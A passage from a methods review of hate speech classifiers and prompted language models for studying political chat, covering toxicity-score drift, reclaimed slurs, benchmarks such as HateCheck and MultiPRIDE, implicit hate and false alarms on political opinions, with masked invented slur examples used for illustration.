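Researchers can avoid training a classifier by describing the categories in a prompt and asking a large language model to choose one. This works well on texts that differ from a classifier's training data. Paschalides and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, on the HateXplain dataset, where it reached a macro-F1 of at least 0.80. On HateCheck, a collection of sentences written to test hate speech classifiers, the same encoder scored 0.33, while GPT-6 Sol scored 0.98 without training on the task.

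Identifying the group seems to be the easier part of the task. Paschalides and colleagues also tested structured decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of permitted answers and return a score for each answer. On HateCheck, all six versions identified the group with a macro-F1 above 0.92, and the best, Jev, reached 0.99. But HateCheck's sentences name the group and cover only seven groups, and the models were asked which group a text referred to, whether or not it attacked them. Chat messages may refer to their target only as "they".

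A prompt can include a study's own definition of hate, but the model may not apply it as intended. Paschalides and colleagues compared results with and without each dataset's definition, for the decision models and for a model made to apply written policies. Agreement with the human labels improved significantly in 8 of 28 comparisons, worsened significantly in another 8 and did not clearly change in the rest. In one case, adding the definition changed 28% of the labels.

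Models can also score identical text differently. For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated more than 1.3 million sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same hateful, neutral and positive phrases. They ran these through seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 (Perspective) to 0.94 (Mistral's service).

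A gap in the average level matters little if researchers can adjust the threshold to compensate. The systems also ranked the targets differently, which is more serious. OpenAI's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average of 0.81 and the same sentences about "woke people" 0.42. Mistral's gave them 0.97 and 0.94. A study that used OpenAI's service could find much more hatred of Christians than of "woke people", while one that used Mistral's would find about the same amount of each.

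Across all seven systems, hateful sentences about ideological groups averaged 0.56, compared with 0.79 for race and 0.82 for sexual orientation. The lower score may be reasonable, since many definitions of hate speech leave out political views. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the models no definition, so their results show that the systems disagree but not which one is right. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact figures are out of date.

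### Checklists

Researchers can break the question of whether a text is hate speech into narrower ones. In xList-Hate, Girón and colleagues ask a language model ten yes/no questions, such as whether the text targets a protected group, contains a slur, calls for exclusion, or only quotes somebody else's hate. They put each question in a separate prompt so that one answer can't influence the next. A decision tree, a short chain of yes/no rules learned from labelled examples, then uses the ten answers to decide whether the text is hate speech, and anyone can see which answers led to the decision.

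Girón and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model, direct prompting scored 0.66 on HateXplain and the checklist scored 0.83. However, the checklist's decision tree had learned from labelled examples in other datasets, while the direct prompt had no labelled examples.

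The table compares the checklist with fine-tuning for classifiers trained on either HateXplain or a second dataset, Measuring Hate Speech. "Others" is the average over four datasets the classifier was not trained on.

| Method | Trained on HateXplain: same dataset | Others | Trained on Measuring Hate Speech: same dataset | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
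| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 12B, checklist | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The checklist does far better than RoBERTa on unfamiliar datasets, but so does fine-tuning the same language model. Most of the checklist's advantage over RoBERTa therefore seems to come from the larger model, not from the questions.

Stronger models may gain nothing from a checklist. Paschalides and colleagues split each dataset's definition into two or three questions and combined the answers with a fixed rule. Neither GPT-6 Sol nor GPT-5.6 Luna improved significantly on any dataset, and Luna lost 6.4 points of macro-F1 on one. The fixed rule could not adapt to a dataset as Girón and colleagues' decision tree can, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

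The xList-Hate questions establish whether a text attacks a protected group but not which one, so researchers studying targets would have to add that question.

### Perspective and toxicity scores

For most of a decade, Perspective was the easiest option. Fortune (2017) reported its launch in February 2017, when the *New York Times* and Wikipedia had already been working with it for months. According to Nieman Lab, it scored each comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports almost two billion uses a day, in 18 languages, and says the tool let the *Times* triple the number of articles open to comments.

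Researchers liked Perspective because it was free and fast and didn't require them to prepare the text. Hartmann and colleagues counted 50 papers that used it to study online discussion and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They also cite a 2025 evaluation in which Perspective detected real-world hate speech better than academic models, though still poorly.

Perspective does not suit a study of target groups because its identity attack score indicates whether a text attacks people for who they are, but not which group it attacks. Comparisons between languages are also doubtful, since *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages.

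Comparisons over time have a further problem, because Jigsaw retrained the model without always announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 99,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored by September 2020. By the time of the rescoring in February 2023, the number with a toxicity score above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, or from 22% to 12%. If a team had scored one election's messages in 2020 and another's in 2023, toxicity could have appeared to halve because of the retraining alone.

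Pozzobon and colleagues also found changes over a shorter gap when they rescored the output of 37 language models from a public benchmark that was only about six months old. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 of the models, and as a result 24 models changed rank.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, citing lower demand for standalone tools of this kind, and will not help users move to another. After that, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore old messages or check a published result by rerunning it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and they urge other researchers to save their own scores with the date and threshold. A team whose data collection continues into 2027 should score a sample with both Perspective and its replacement before the closure.

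The obvious replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, an open-source model, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that users call it by a single name ending in "latest", and that OpenAI can change the model behind that name.

### Choosing a classifier

A team that has labelled thousands of messages from its own chat has good reason to train an encoder on them, because even a simple classifier trained on labelled data can beat a leading language model. When Paschalides and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol to sort HateXplain posts into hateful, offensive and normal, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.60. A classifier that only counts words and letter sequences scored 0.64 after training on about 15,000 labelled posts from the same dataset.

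Cardiff NLP's *twitter-roberta-base-hate-multiclass-latest* is useful when a team has too few labels to train a classifier, or when other researchers need to repeat the count exactly. The model is a 499-megabyte file that a team can store with its data and run on its own computers, so private messages need not go to an outside company. It is a better choice for sexism, which it learned from nearly 8,000 tweets in seven datasets, than for disability or religion.

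A prompted language model can label a target that no ready-made classifier covers, such as a party's supporters. In a test by Paschalides and colleagues, labeling 1,000 short texts cost $1.18 with GPT-6 Sol, $0.12 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.03 with Jev. For 30 million messages, that comes to about $35,000, $3,600 and $1,000. Researchers can save money by having a fast model label everything and sending only its least certain cases to a stronger one. When Paschalides and colleagues tried this on three datasets, macro-F1 was higher on all three than with the fast model alone.

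A checklist makes sense when readers need to see the reasons for each label, but it can be slow. On one graphics card, Gemma 3 12B took 0.7 seconds per text to answer Girón and colleagues' ten questions, so 30 million messages would take about eight months. Sampling the messages or using more cards would shorten that. A toxicity score is appropriate when the question is about rudeness or hostility in general.

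When a company hosts the model, it's best to score the whole collection in a single run and record the model's version, the prompt and the date. If new messages keep arriving, researchers can set aside a fixed sample and rescore it with every new batch, a precaution adapted from one that Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. If the sample's scores change, the older messages need rescoring too.

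## Slurs in non-hateful use

A slur can appear in an attack, but also in a joke between friends, a news report or a complaint about bigotry. Classifiers often flag all of these as hate speech. Some communities use slurs among themselves far more than others, so the false positives are concentrated in particular servers and can make their members look hateful.

### Six uses of the same words

A labelling rule has to separate at least six uses of a slur. The examples are invented.

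| Use | Example | Hateful? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | "No f*gs in the White House" | Yes |
| Reclaimed use | A gay member to gay friends: "This old f*g voted at 7 a.m., where are you all?" | No |
| Friendly insult | "You won the bet, b*tch, drinks are on me" | Depends on the definition |
| Quotation or report | "The heckler called her a b*tch on live TV" | No |
| Counter-speech | "Anyone who says 'f*g' in here gets banned" | No |
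| Harmless second meaning | A British member: "Popping out for a f*g, back before the debate" | No |

A quoted slur is harmless only if the writer doesn't endorse it, so "He called her a b*tch and he was right" is an attack. Friendly insults need an explicit rule, because reasonable definitions disagree about them. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli et al., 2026) treats an anti-gay slur as derogatory even when one friend teases another with it, on the grounds that it still perpetuates a stereotype. A study that follows this rule will find more hate in servers where friends tease each other this way.

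*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* separates two kinds of reclaimed use. In pride reclamation, a word such as "queer" becomes an acceptable name for the group. In insular reclamation, members share a word, such as the n-word, that remains unacceptable as a name for them. A classifier can learn that "queer" is usually harmless, but the n-word is harder to classify because the same sentence may be friendly from a Black speaker and an attack from a white one.

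### How keyword searches teach the wrong rule

Hateful posts are rare, so people who build datasets often search for slurs and label what they find. Suppose a search returns 1,000 posts containing a certain slur, and 900 of them are attacks. A classifier can be right about 90% of these posts by labeling every post with the slur as hateful. In a server where friends use the word among themselves and only 100 of 1,000 uses are attacks, the same rule is wrong 90% of the time. Testing the classifier on posts from the original search won't reveal this problem, because most of those posts are attacks.

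Antypas and Camacho-Collados found two non-hateful uses of slurs among the errors of their seven-class models. One tweet wished somebody a happy birthday and called them a b*tch and a h*e. The other told someone named Lana "i love you b*tch". The encoder trained only on HateXplain, whose creators had used lists of hateful words to find posts, labelled both tweets as sexism. When trained on all 13 datasets, the same encoder correctly labelled both as not hate. Two hand-picked tweets don't establish an error rate, but messages like these are common between friends.

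The 13-dataset model's classification is more debatable for a tweet whose writer guessed that a man was "some old n*gga named Clyde". The model classified the tweet as not hate, while the dataset labels it as racism. Antypas and Camacho-Collados point out that the tweet may not be hateful, depending on who wrote it and about whom.

### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) published the first systematic test of these errors in *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 people at organizations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups that each test one ability. They kept only cases on which at least four of five labellers agreed with the intended label.

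They tested four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, an encoder similar to RoBERTa. They fine-tuned one on the tweets of Davidson and colleagues and the other on a larger Twitter dataset. The other two were the commercial services Perspective, with a threshold of 0.5 on its identity attack score, and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of cases that each classifier flagged as hateful. Only the percentages in the first row should be high.

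| Test | Cases | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, larger dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful slurs | 144 | 60 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 60 | 67 | 72 | 81 |
| Harmless second meanings | 30 | 33 | 30 | 37 | 67 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | 73 | 67 | 84 | 20 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 141 | 71 | 70 | 82 | 21 |
| Harmless swearing | 100 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

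Every classifier flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones, so the classifiers clearly hadn't learned to tell the two uses apart. Because the mix of slurs may differ between the two tests, this doesn't prove that they were more likely to flag a slur when it was reclaimed. They did handle ordinary swearing well, so they didn't treat every rude word as hateful.

SiftNinja flagged only 9% of the hateful cases in HateCheck but 81% of the reclaimed slurs, roughly as a list of forbidden words would. Its better results on counter-speech probably reflect how little it flagged overall. The counter-speech cases mostly repeat hateful phrases rather than slurs, as in an objection to people who call a group "scum".

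How the models handled individual reclaimed slurs depended heavily on their training data. The BERT trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets wrongly flagged 2 of the 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word, while the other BERT flagged all 19. For "queer", the first model flagged all 15 reclaimed uses and the second flagged only 4. Both models have the same architecture, so the difference must come from what they learned in fine-tuning.

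Today's best models do far better on HateCheck as a whole, with GPT-6 Sol reaching a macro-F1 of 0.98. However, reclaimed slurs make up only 2% of the cases. A classifier that flagged all 81 of them as hateful and got everything else right would still score 0.97, so researchers should look at the results for this test separately. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten other languages, has no tests for reclaimed slurs or harmless second meanings, because most of those languages lack direct equivalents. Researchers who study chat in those languages have to write their own tests.

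### When the text doesn't settle it

HateCheck's cases are deliberately clear, but many real posts are ambiguous. For *IYKYK*, 21 people from the Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities labelled 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (the anti-gay slur) and the b-word. Six to nine people labelled each set, all from a community that had reclaimed the word.

Agreement among the annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.33 on any question, including whether the slur was derogatory. When they judged which kind of reclamation, if any, a post showed, alpha ranged from 0.05 for the n-word to 0.18 for the b-word. One annotator read "b*tches want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to Beyoncé, another saw no meaning in it, and they gave the post opposite labels for context.

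The labellers also judged whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, once supposing that the author belonged to the group and once supposing that the author did not. The study compared the share who said yes with Perspective's identity attack score. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective gave no post with the n-word a score below 0.40. In effect, it scored these posts as if outsiders had written them. For the f-word, the two gaps were about equal (0.31 and 0.30), and for the b-word, Perspective was slightly closer to the labellers' view of posts by women (0.18 against 0.22).

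Some of the largest gaps had simpler causes. Perspective gave high scores to a post about smoking 20 "f*gs" at once and to one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. A person who knows British slang or the song can correct these errors without knowing anything about the post's author.

The 300 posts can't show how common such errors are, because the researchers chose posts that another classifier, Detoxify, had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. They recruited the labellers through groups for people in AI research, who may not think like most members of their communities.

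Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, asked language models whether each slur in the same posts was reclaimed or derogatory, and compared the answers with the labellers' majority vote. They tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's moderation service, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as a baseline.

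Cohen's kappa across all three slurs ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only when the prompt defined the two uses. Overall, moderation systems were no better than general-purpose models.

Results were worst for the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative and the best was 0.04. These scores are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because no classifier can agree closely with a majority vote that is itself almost random. When *IYKYK* asked only whether the n-word was reclaimed, without distinguishing the two kinds, alpha among annotators was −0.025.

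WildGuard, which was built for the different task of screening requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so its output indicated almost nothing beyond the presence of a slur. LlamaGuard 3's policy covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which shouldn't include reclaimed slurs, but the model still flagged many reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word.

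The general-purpose models in this audit date from 2024 or earlier. Models from late 2026 may well recognize more song lyrics and slang, but they can't determine an author's identity from a post that doesn't reveal it.

### Slang and dialect

Classifiers can also mistake a community's ordinary speech for abuse. Chance and Chang review research going back to 2019 that found hate speech classifiers associated features of African-American English with toxicity. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) describes an early response in which other researchers reweighted training examples so that BERT would label fewer tweets in this dialect offensive. The problem matters for elections because African Americans mostly vote for one party, so a classifier that misclassifies their dialect will inflate that party's hate speech count.

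A more recent test covers queer slang, much of which comes from African-American speech. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) collected sentences from film subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, covering more than 500 slang terms. They ran the 3,405 sentences that they judged harmless through two classifiers with a threshold of 0.5. One, which helps to filter web text for training language models, labelled 266 (7.81%) toxic. The other, a version of HateBERT trained to detect implicit hate, labelled 1,061 (31.16%) toxic.

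All of these are false alarms if the labels are right. One person labelled most of the collection, but 33 volunteers from the queer community checked 12% of it, and their judgements of harm agreed moderately well with the original ones. The percentages don't show how much of the error comes from the slang, since both classifiers would presumably flag some harmless sentences without it.

Reclaimed slurs received the highest toxicity scores, but some terms that aren't slurs scored as high. These included "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family", both from drag culture and historically associated with African-American and Latine communities. "C*nty", which is praise in drag slang, may have scored high because the classifiers treated it as the ordinary insult.

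Veloso and colleagues also measured how well small language models predict the sentences, which indicates how familiar the models are with the slang. Models trained on 25 different mixtures of text all did worse on African-American and Latine slang than on terms without a particular ethnic origin. The test measured only prediction, so it doesn't show how often a classifier built on such a model would wrongly flag harmless messages. The collection also doesn't cover African-American English in general, so a study of US political chat would need its own sample of harmless messages in that dialect.

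### The MultiPRIDE competition

Most of these tests used off-the-shelf classifiers, but in *MultiPRIDE*, 19 teams built systems specifically to recognize reclaimed slurs. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, gave the teams social media posts with LGBTQ+ terms in three languages. Five native speakers had labelled each post as a reclaimed use or not. The organizers fine-tuned an encoder as the baseline.

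| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Agreement (alpha) | Baseline macro-F1 | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The systems did best in Italian, the language where people agreed most. Italian was also easier because single words indicated whether a use was reclaimed. Three variants of one slur occurred 61 times in the test posts, always reclaimed, while only 5 of 456 posts with "trans" were reclaimed uses. A system could therefore score well by memorizing words, but this would not help with a slur that is sometimes reclaimed and sometimes not.

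The organizers had also looked for reclaimed uses by searching for words such as "pride" and "rainbow". They acknowledge that a system may have learned to look for these words. Such a system might miss the reclaimed use when a gay member of a political chat greets friends with a slur, because the greeting is unlikely to include them.

The macro-F1 scores make the English results look better than they are. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues' system had the fifth-best English score, 0.62, but this is the average of an F1 of 0.31 for reclaimed uses and 0.93 for all other posts. The system found about a third of the reclaimed uses, and 70% of the posts it labelled as reclaimed were not reclaimed uses.

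The competition also has a narrower purpose than hate speech detection. Its "not reclaimed" label covers both attacks and neutral uses of "gay" and "trans", so researchers can't use even an accurate system to identify which of the posts with that label are hateful.

### Remedies

Röttger and colleagues suggest adding reclaimed slurs and counter-speech to the training data, but warn that these may bring new biases. The two birthday-style tweets in the Cardiff study suggest that more varied training data helps. The added examples should come from the kind of chat under study, because a classifier trained on a slur only in friendly messages may start to miss attacks. In MultiPRIDE, seven teams created extra training posts, many by translating posts into another language and back. Translating this way produces new wordings of the same few situations, and no team came close to solving the English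 task.

**Descriptions of terms.** A language model may judge a slur better if the prompt explains its meanings. Liartis and colleagues compiled 3,904 English terms from Wiktionary, with a description of when each is and isn't offensive. Their system searches a text for these terms and gives the matching descriptions to a language model, which decides whether the use is derogatory. In a separate step, the model looks for attacks on a group without using the list. The system flags the text if either step finds hate.

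On about 600 English tweets, the list raised F1 from 0.84 to 0.90 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, but F1 stayed at 0.82 with a much smaller model based on Llama. The gain with Claude came entirely from finding more hate, as recall rose from 0.76 to 0.89 while precision slipped from 0.93 to 0.92. With the smaller model, precision fell from 0.87 to 0.82. Lower precision is likely with this design, because the second step can only add flags and can't remove a false alarm. To reduce false alarms, the description would have to overrule the other step, which Liartis and colleagues did not test.

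Chance and Chang tried general definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" instead of descriptions of single words. F1 for reclaimed uses rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for four systems and fell for two, Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, one of the four that improved, became more lenient in general. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it may miss more attacks. The models' explanations are not a reliable check, because they repeated the wording of the new definitions even when the label was wrong.

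**Earlier messages.** "You f*gs are unbelievable" may be affectionate after a friend's photos from a Pride march and hostile after a link about same-sex marriage. Showing the classifier the preceding messages could settle many such cases, as well as many involving quotations or song lyrics. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues cite a study of Spanish-language posts about the pandemic in which adding context, such as the thread or topic, raised macro-F1 by up to 5.5 points. That study was not about slurs, and many chat replies aren't linked to the message they answer. The classifier may also flag a harmless reply because the message before it contains a slur, so the prompt should mark clearly which message to label.

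**The speaker's identity.** The meaning of a slur can depend on who is speaking, so MultiPRIDE tested whether classifiers do better with information about the speaker. It gave teams the posters' profile biographies for the Italian and Spanish data. More than half of the systems that ran both with and without biographies did worse with them. The largest gain in macro-F1 was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. One team blamed biographies such as "Music lover" and "Madrid", which don't indicate whether the poster is gay.

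Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had a language model guess from each tweet and biography whether the author was part of the LGBTQ+ community or close to it. They trained an encoder on these guesses and combined it with a second encoder that detected reclaimed slurs. The combined model's macro-F1 was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary encoder that read the same text. The differences were not statistically significant. The guesses added little new information because they came from text the ordinary encoder already had.

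Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge objections about privacy, consent and stereotyping. They used the guesses only for training and published no results about individuals. The danger is greater in a study of political chat, because a leaked file linking accounts and their political messages to a guessed race or sexual orientation could seriously harm people. The guesses also rely on stereotypes. A program that infers race from dialect will misclassify Black members who write standard English and white members who imitate Black slang.

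Even a correct guess about a writer's identity may not settle what a slur means. Chance and Chang note that members of a group sometimes use slurs against that group to put each other down. Guessing identity is hard to justify when it has so little measured benefit. Using what people say about themselves in the conversation, for example when a message begins "As a gay man", is less intrusive.

### How a camp can look more hateful than it is

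Suppose two server groups, A and B, each post 10,000 messages, of which 200 are hateful. A classifier catches 150 of the 200 in each group. It also flags 60% of harmless messages that contain a slur, which is about the better BERT model's error rate on HateCheck's reclaimed slurs. Members of group B use slurs among themselves much more often than members of group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
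| Hateful messages that the classifier flags | 150 | 150 |
| Harmless messages with a slur | 50 | 550 |
| Flagged harmless messages with a slur (60%) | 30 | 330 |
| Other flagged harmless messages | 120 | 120 |
| All flagged messages | 300 (3%) | 600 (6%) |

The classifier makes group B look twice as hateful as group A, although the prevalence of hate speech is 2% in both. It treats harmless slurs the same way in both groups, but group B's members use them more often, so the classifier's overall false-positive rate is 4.6% for group B and 1.5% for group A.

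The error can even reverse the order of the groups. If group B had only 100 hateful messages and the classifier caught 75 of them, it would still flag 525 messages (5.25%), a higher share than in the more hateful group.

Breaking the result down by target can make it more misleading. If most of group B's non-hateful slurs are reclaimed anti-gay words, most of the false positives will probably be counted as hate based on sexual orientation. A server group with many gay members could then appear the more homophobic of the two.

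A quick check is to repeat the comparison without messages that contain slurs. Suppose 50 of the 150 correctly flagged messages in each group contain one. Removing all messages with slurs then leaves 220 flagged messages in each group, so the whole difference came from the removed messages. This doesn't prove that the difference was false, because a group with more friendly slurs could also have more hostile ones. Someone has to read a sample of those messages from each group and can then use the error rates to correct the totals.

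## Missed hate, false alarms on politics and wrong targets

Classifiers often miss hate speech that contains no slurs or other telltale words, and researchers can't find it with a keyword search. Classifiers also mistake political opinions for hate and attribute attacks to the wrong group. Applying a classifier to a new platform or year can make any of these errors more common.

### Hate without hateful words

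Each of these invented messages attacks a group in ordinary words:

- Stereotype: "Keep her away from the budget, you know how women are with credit cards."
- Sarcasm: "A woman with the nuclear codes, what could possibly go wrong?"
- Coded word: "The globalists picked the candidate again," where "globalists" stands for Jews.

A fine-tuned encoder learns which words and phrasings go with hate in its training data, but messages that only imply hate contain few such cues. To label these messages correctly, it would have to infer the writer's unstated claim. Coded words are harder still, because some people use "globalists" to mean Jews and others use it to mean supporters of free trade.

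*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested 12 systems on 4,745 hateful posts and three machine-written versions of each. The first version turns the hostile claim into a reasonable-sounding argument. For example, it states that groups which increase crime harm the community and that this group increases crime in the town, leaving the reader to conclude that the group should be expelled. The second version also replaces the group's name with a coded reference. The third is a social media post full of disclaimers and insinuation that never names the group.

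The table gives the percentage of posts that each kind of system recognized as hateful. For the last row, three people checked 500 posts from each rewritten version, and the figure is the percentage in which at least two of them could find the hostile claim.

| | Original | Argument | Coded group | Insinuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three encoders | 57 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Three moderation models | 70 | 35 | 38 | 18 |
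| Four open language models | 91 | 65 | 45 | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92 | 70 | 49 | 50 |
| All 12 systems | 77 | 44 | 33 | 21 |
| People | – | 85 | 76 | 64 |

Some of the decline occurred because veiled hostility is hard even for people to recognize. They found the hostile claim in only 64% of the most veiled posts, while the encoders caught only 7% of those posts. The rewritten posts were fairly realistic, since people trying to tell them from real tweets were right only 57% of the time. But the test contained no harmless posts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The encoder averages also may not apply to the Discord study, because the three encoders did not include the Cardiff model and one of them caught only a quarter of even the original posts.

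Su and colleagues also added the missing step of the argument to the text. One small model, Qwen3-4B, then detected 92% of the insinuating posts, up from 23%. The added step is itself a hostile statement, such as a claim that the group harms the community, so the model could evidently recognize explicit hostility.

Background knowledge helps less. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write a neutral note explaining the people, events and implied meanings in each tweet, then gave the note and the tweet to a small classifier. On tweets from the accounts of known hate groups, the best way of combining the note and tweet raised F1 for hate from 0.65 to 0.69. Pasting the note after the tweet raised it to 0.66, and asking Gemini for the label directly gave 0.65.

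In one test, a language model explained antisemitic dogwhistles (expressions with a hidden meaning for insiders) better when the prompt defined the word "dogwhistle". *IYKYK* (2025), a paper on extremist language unrelated to the slur study with a similar title, cites this test, which used a glossary of 300 such expressions.

Many studies of hate speech detection don't deal with implicit hate at all. In a review of 56 studies summarized by Vergani (2026) in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, only 30% fully addressed it.

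Missed hate can distort a comparison between camps if one camp is blunter than the other. For example, if one camp's moderators ban anyone who uses a slur, its members may phrase the same hostility more carefully. The classifier will then miss more of it, which makes their servers look more tolerant. A warning sign is that nearly every flagged message contains a slur or an open insult. To find the missed hate, someone has to read messages that the classifier didn't flag, such as those that mention a listed group or that other members objected to.

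### Meaning that depends on the previous message

Suppose one member asks whether Muslims should be allowed to hold office and another answers, "Obviously not." The answer attacks Muslims, but a classifier given only those two words cannot detect the attack. *Context Matters* (2025) points out that most research still classifies messages without the surrounding conversation.

Missing context can also make the right label disputable. In one tweet that Antypas and Camacho-Collados discuss, the writer says a woman is not a historian and "jihadi" is the correct term. The dataset labels the tweet as religious hate, but the model labelled it as not hate. The tweet is an attack if the woman is simply a Muslim scholar, but could be a fair description if she has joined an armed group.

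Context often makes a message look less abusive. Brook and Markov cite a study in which people relabelled a dataset with the surrounding conversation in view, and the share of posts they called abusive fell from 18% to 10%. A classifier trained on posts labelled in isolation may therefore flag too many posts.

Giving the classifier the previous message doesn't reliably fix these errors. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* fine-tuned four multilingual encoders on 7,388 comment-reply pairs, mostly tweets about US politics. It trained each encoder once on the reply alone and once on both texts.

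| Encoder | F1 for hateful replies, reply alone | With the earlier comment |
|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| mmBERT-base | 0.55 | 0.37 |

One possible reason is that the encoder processes the two texts as a single sequence and may not distinguish them. The labels also limit how well any encoder could perform, because people agreed only moderately on which English tweets were hateful (alpha 0.46).

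Context may help more with identifying who is under attack. In an earlier study that Brook and Markov review, adding previous replies to Facebook comments about migrants raised F1 for identifying the target by 6 points. This makes sense for messages such as "They're all parasites", which are plainly hostile but don't name the group.

Researchers can look for this error by comparing the share of messages flagged at different lengths. If the classifier flags many long messages in a heated channel but almost none under five words, it is probably missing hateful short replies. Before adding context to millions of messages, it's worth testing on a hand-labelled sample whether the context makes the classifier's labels more accurate.

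### Political opinions flagged as hate

Antypas and Camacho-Collados give two examples of tweets that their best two-class model classified as hate but that are labeled not hate in the datasets. One reads "Meanwhile in Spain..#stopimmigration". The other is an angry tweet that says Congress should be fired on the spot and adds the hashtags #BuildThatWall and #stopwastingmytaxdollars.

Both tweets can be read as statements of a policy view. The first calls for less immigration, and the second calls for a border wall and blames Congress. Neither insults immigrants, and the second attacks only politicians. On this reading, a classifier that labels such tweets as hate counts one side's platform as abuse.

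On the other reading, the slogans express a hostility to immigrants that their supporters would recognize. "Meanwhile in Spain" seems to comment on something, perhaps a photo or a news story. The hashtag could mean that the migrants themselves are repellent if it appeared under a picture of them coming ashore. Antypas and Camacho-Collados see "hateful undertones" in both tweets but say they may not be hate speech without the broader context. A study of elections needs a written rule for such cases. It could count a demand to restrict immigration as hate only if the message also demeans immigrants.

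The training data could explain the errors in several ways. If hateful tweets about immigrants often contain a slogan, an encoder can learn to treat the slogan as a sign of hate, much as it does with slurs. Antypas and Camacho-Collados also used a broad definition of hate speech when they combined the datasets. Where they had the individual votes, they accepted a label if at least two people had chosen it, even without a majority. In one dataset, they counted offensive tweets aimed at any group as hate, assuming the group was probably a protected one. An insult to conservatives or liberals could enter the training data as hate speech this way.

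Two tweets can't show how often this happens, but the model's scores suggest it is weak on related subjects. Its lowest macro-F1 across the 12 test sets was 0.54, on tweets about immigrants and women. That figure covers both groups and doesn't separate false alarms from misses. On tweets from the 2020 US election, a BERT encoder scored 0.74 when trained on about 2,100 tweets from the same election dataset, but 0.61 when trained on 58,000 tweets from all the datasets. The election dataset counts name-calling as hateful or offensive, which may explain some of that gap.

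Buzelin and colleagues used the seven-class model on Discord, but Antypas and Camacho-Collados don't report this error for that model. Its training data leave out the offensive tweets about unspecified groups but include the hateful tweets about immigrants. Researchers can easily test whether it flags immigration slogans, and they should do so before comparing the camps.

The error can also affect the other camp. "Men shouldn't make laws about abortion" is a political opinion about who should decide, but a classifier could label it sexist because it would exclude one sex from a decision. Which camp is affected more depends on the campaign's slogans.

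Making the classifier more sensitive to veiled hate may increase false alarms on political speech. Su and colleagues found that politics was among the hardest subjects for detecting veiled hostility, because the hostility often takes the form of a policy proposal. A classifier that catches "They bring crime, so close the border" may also flag "Close the border".

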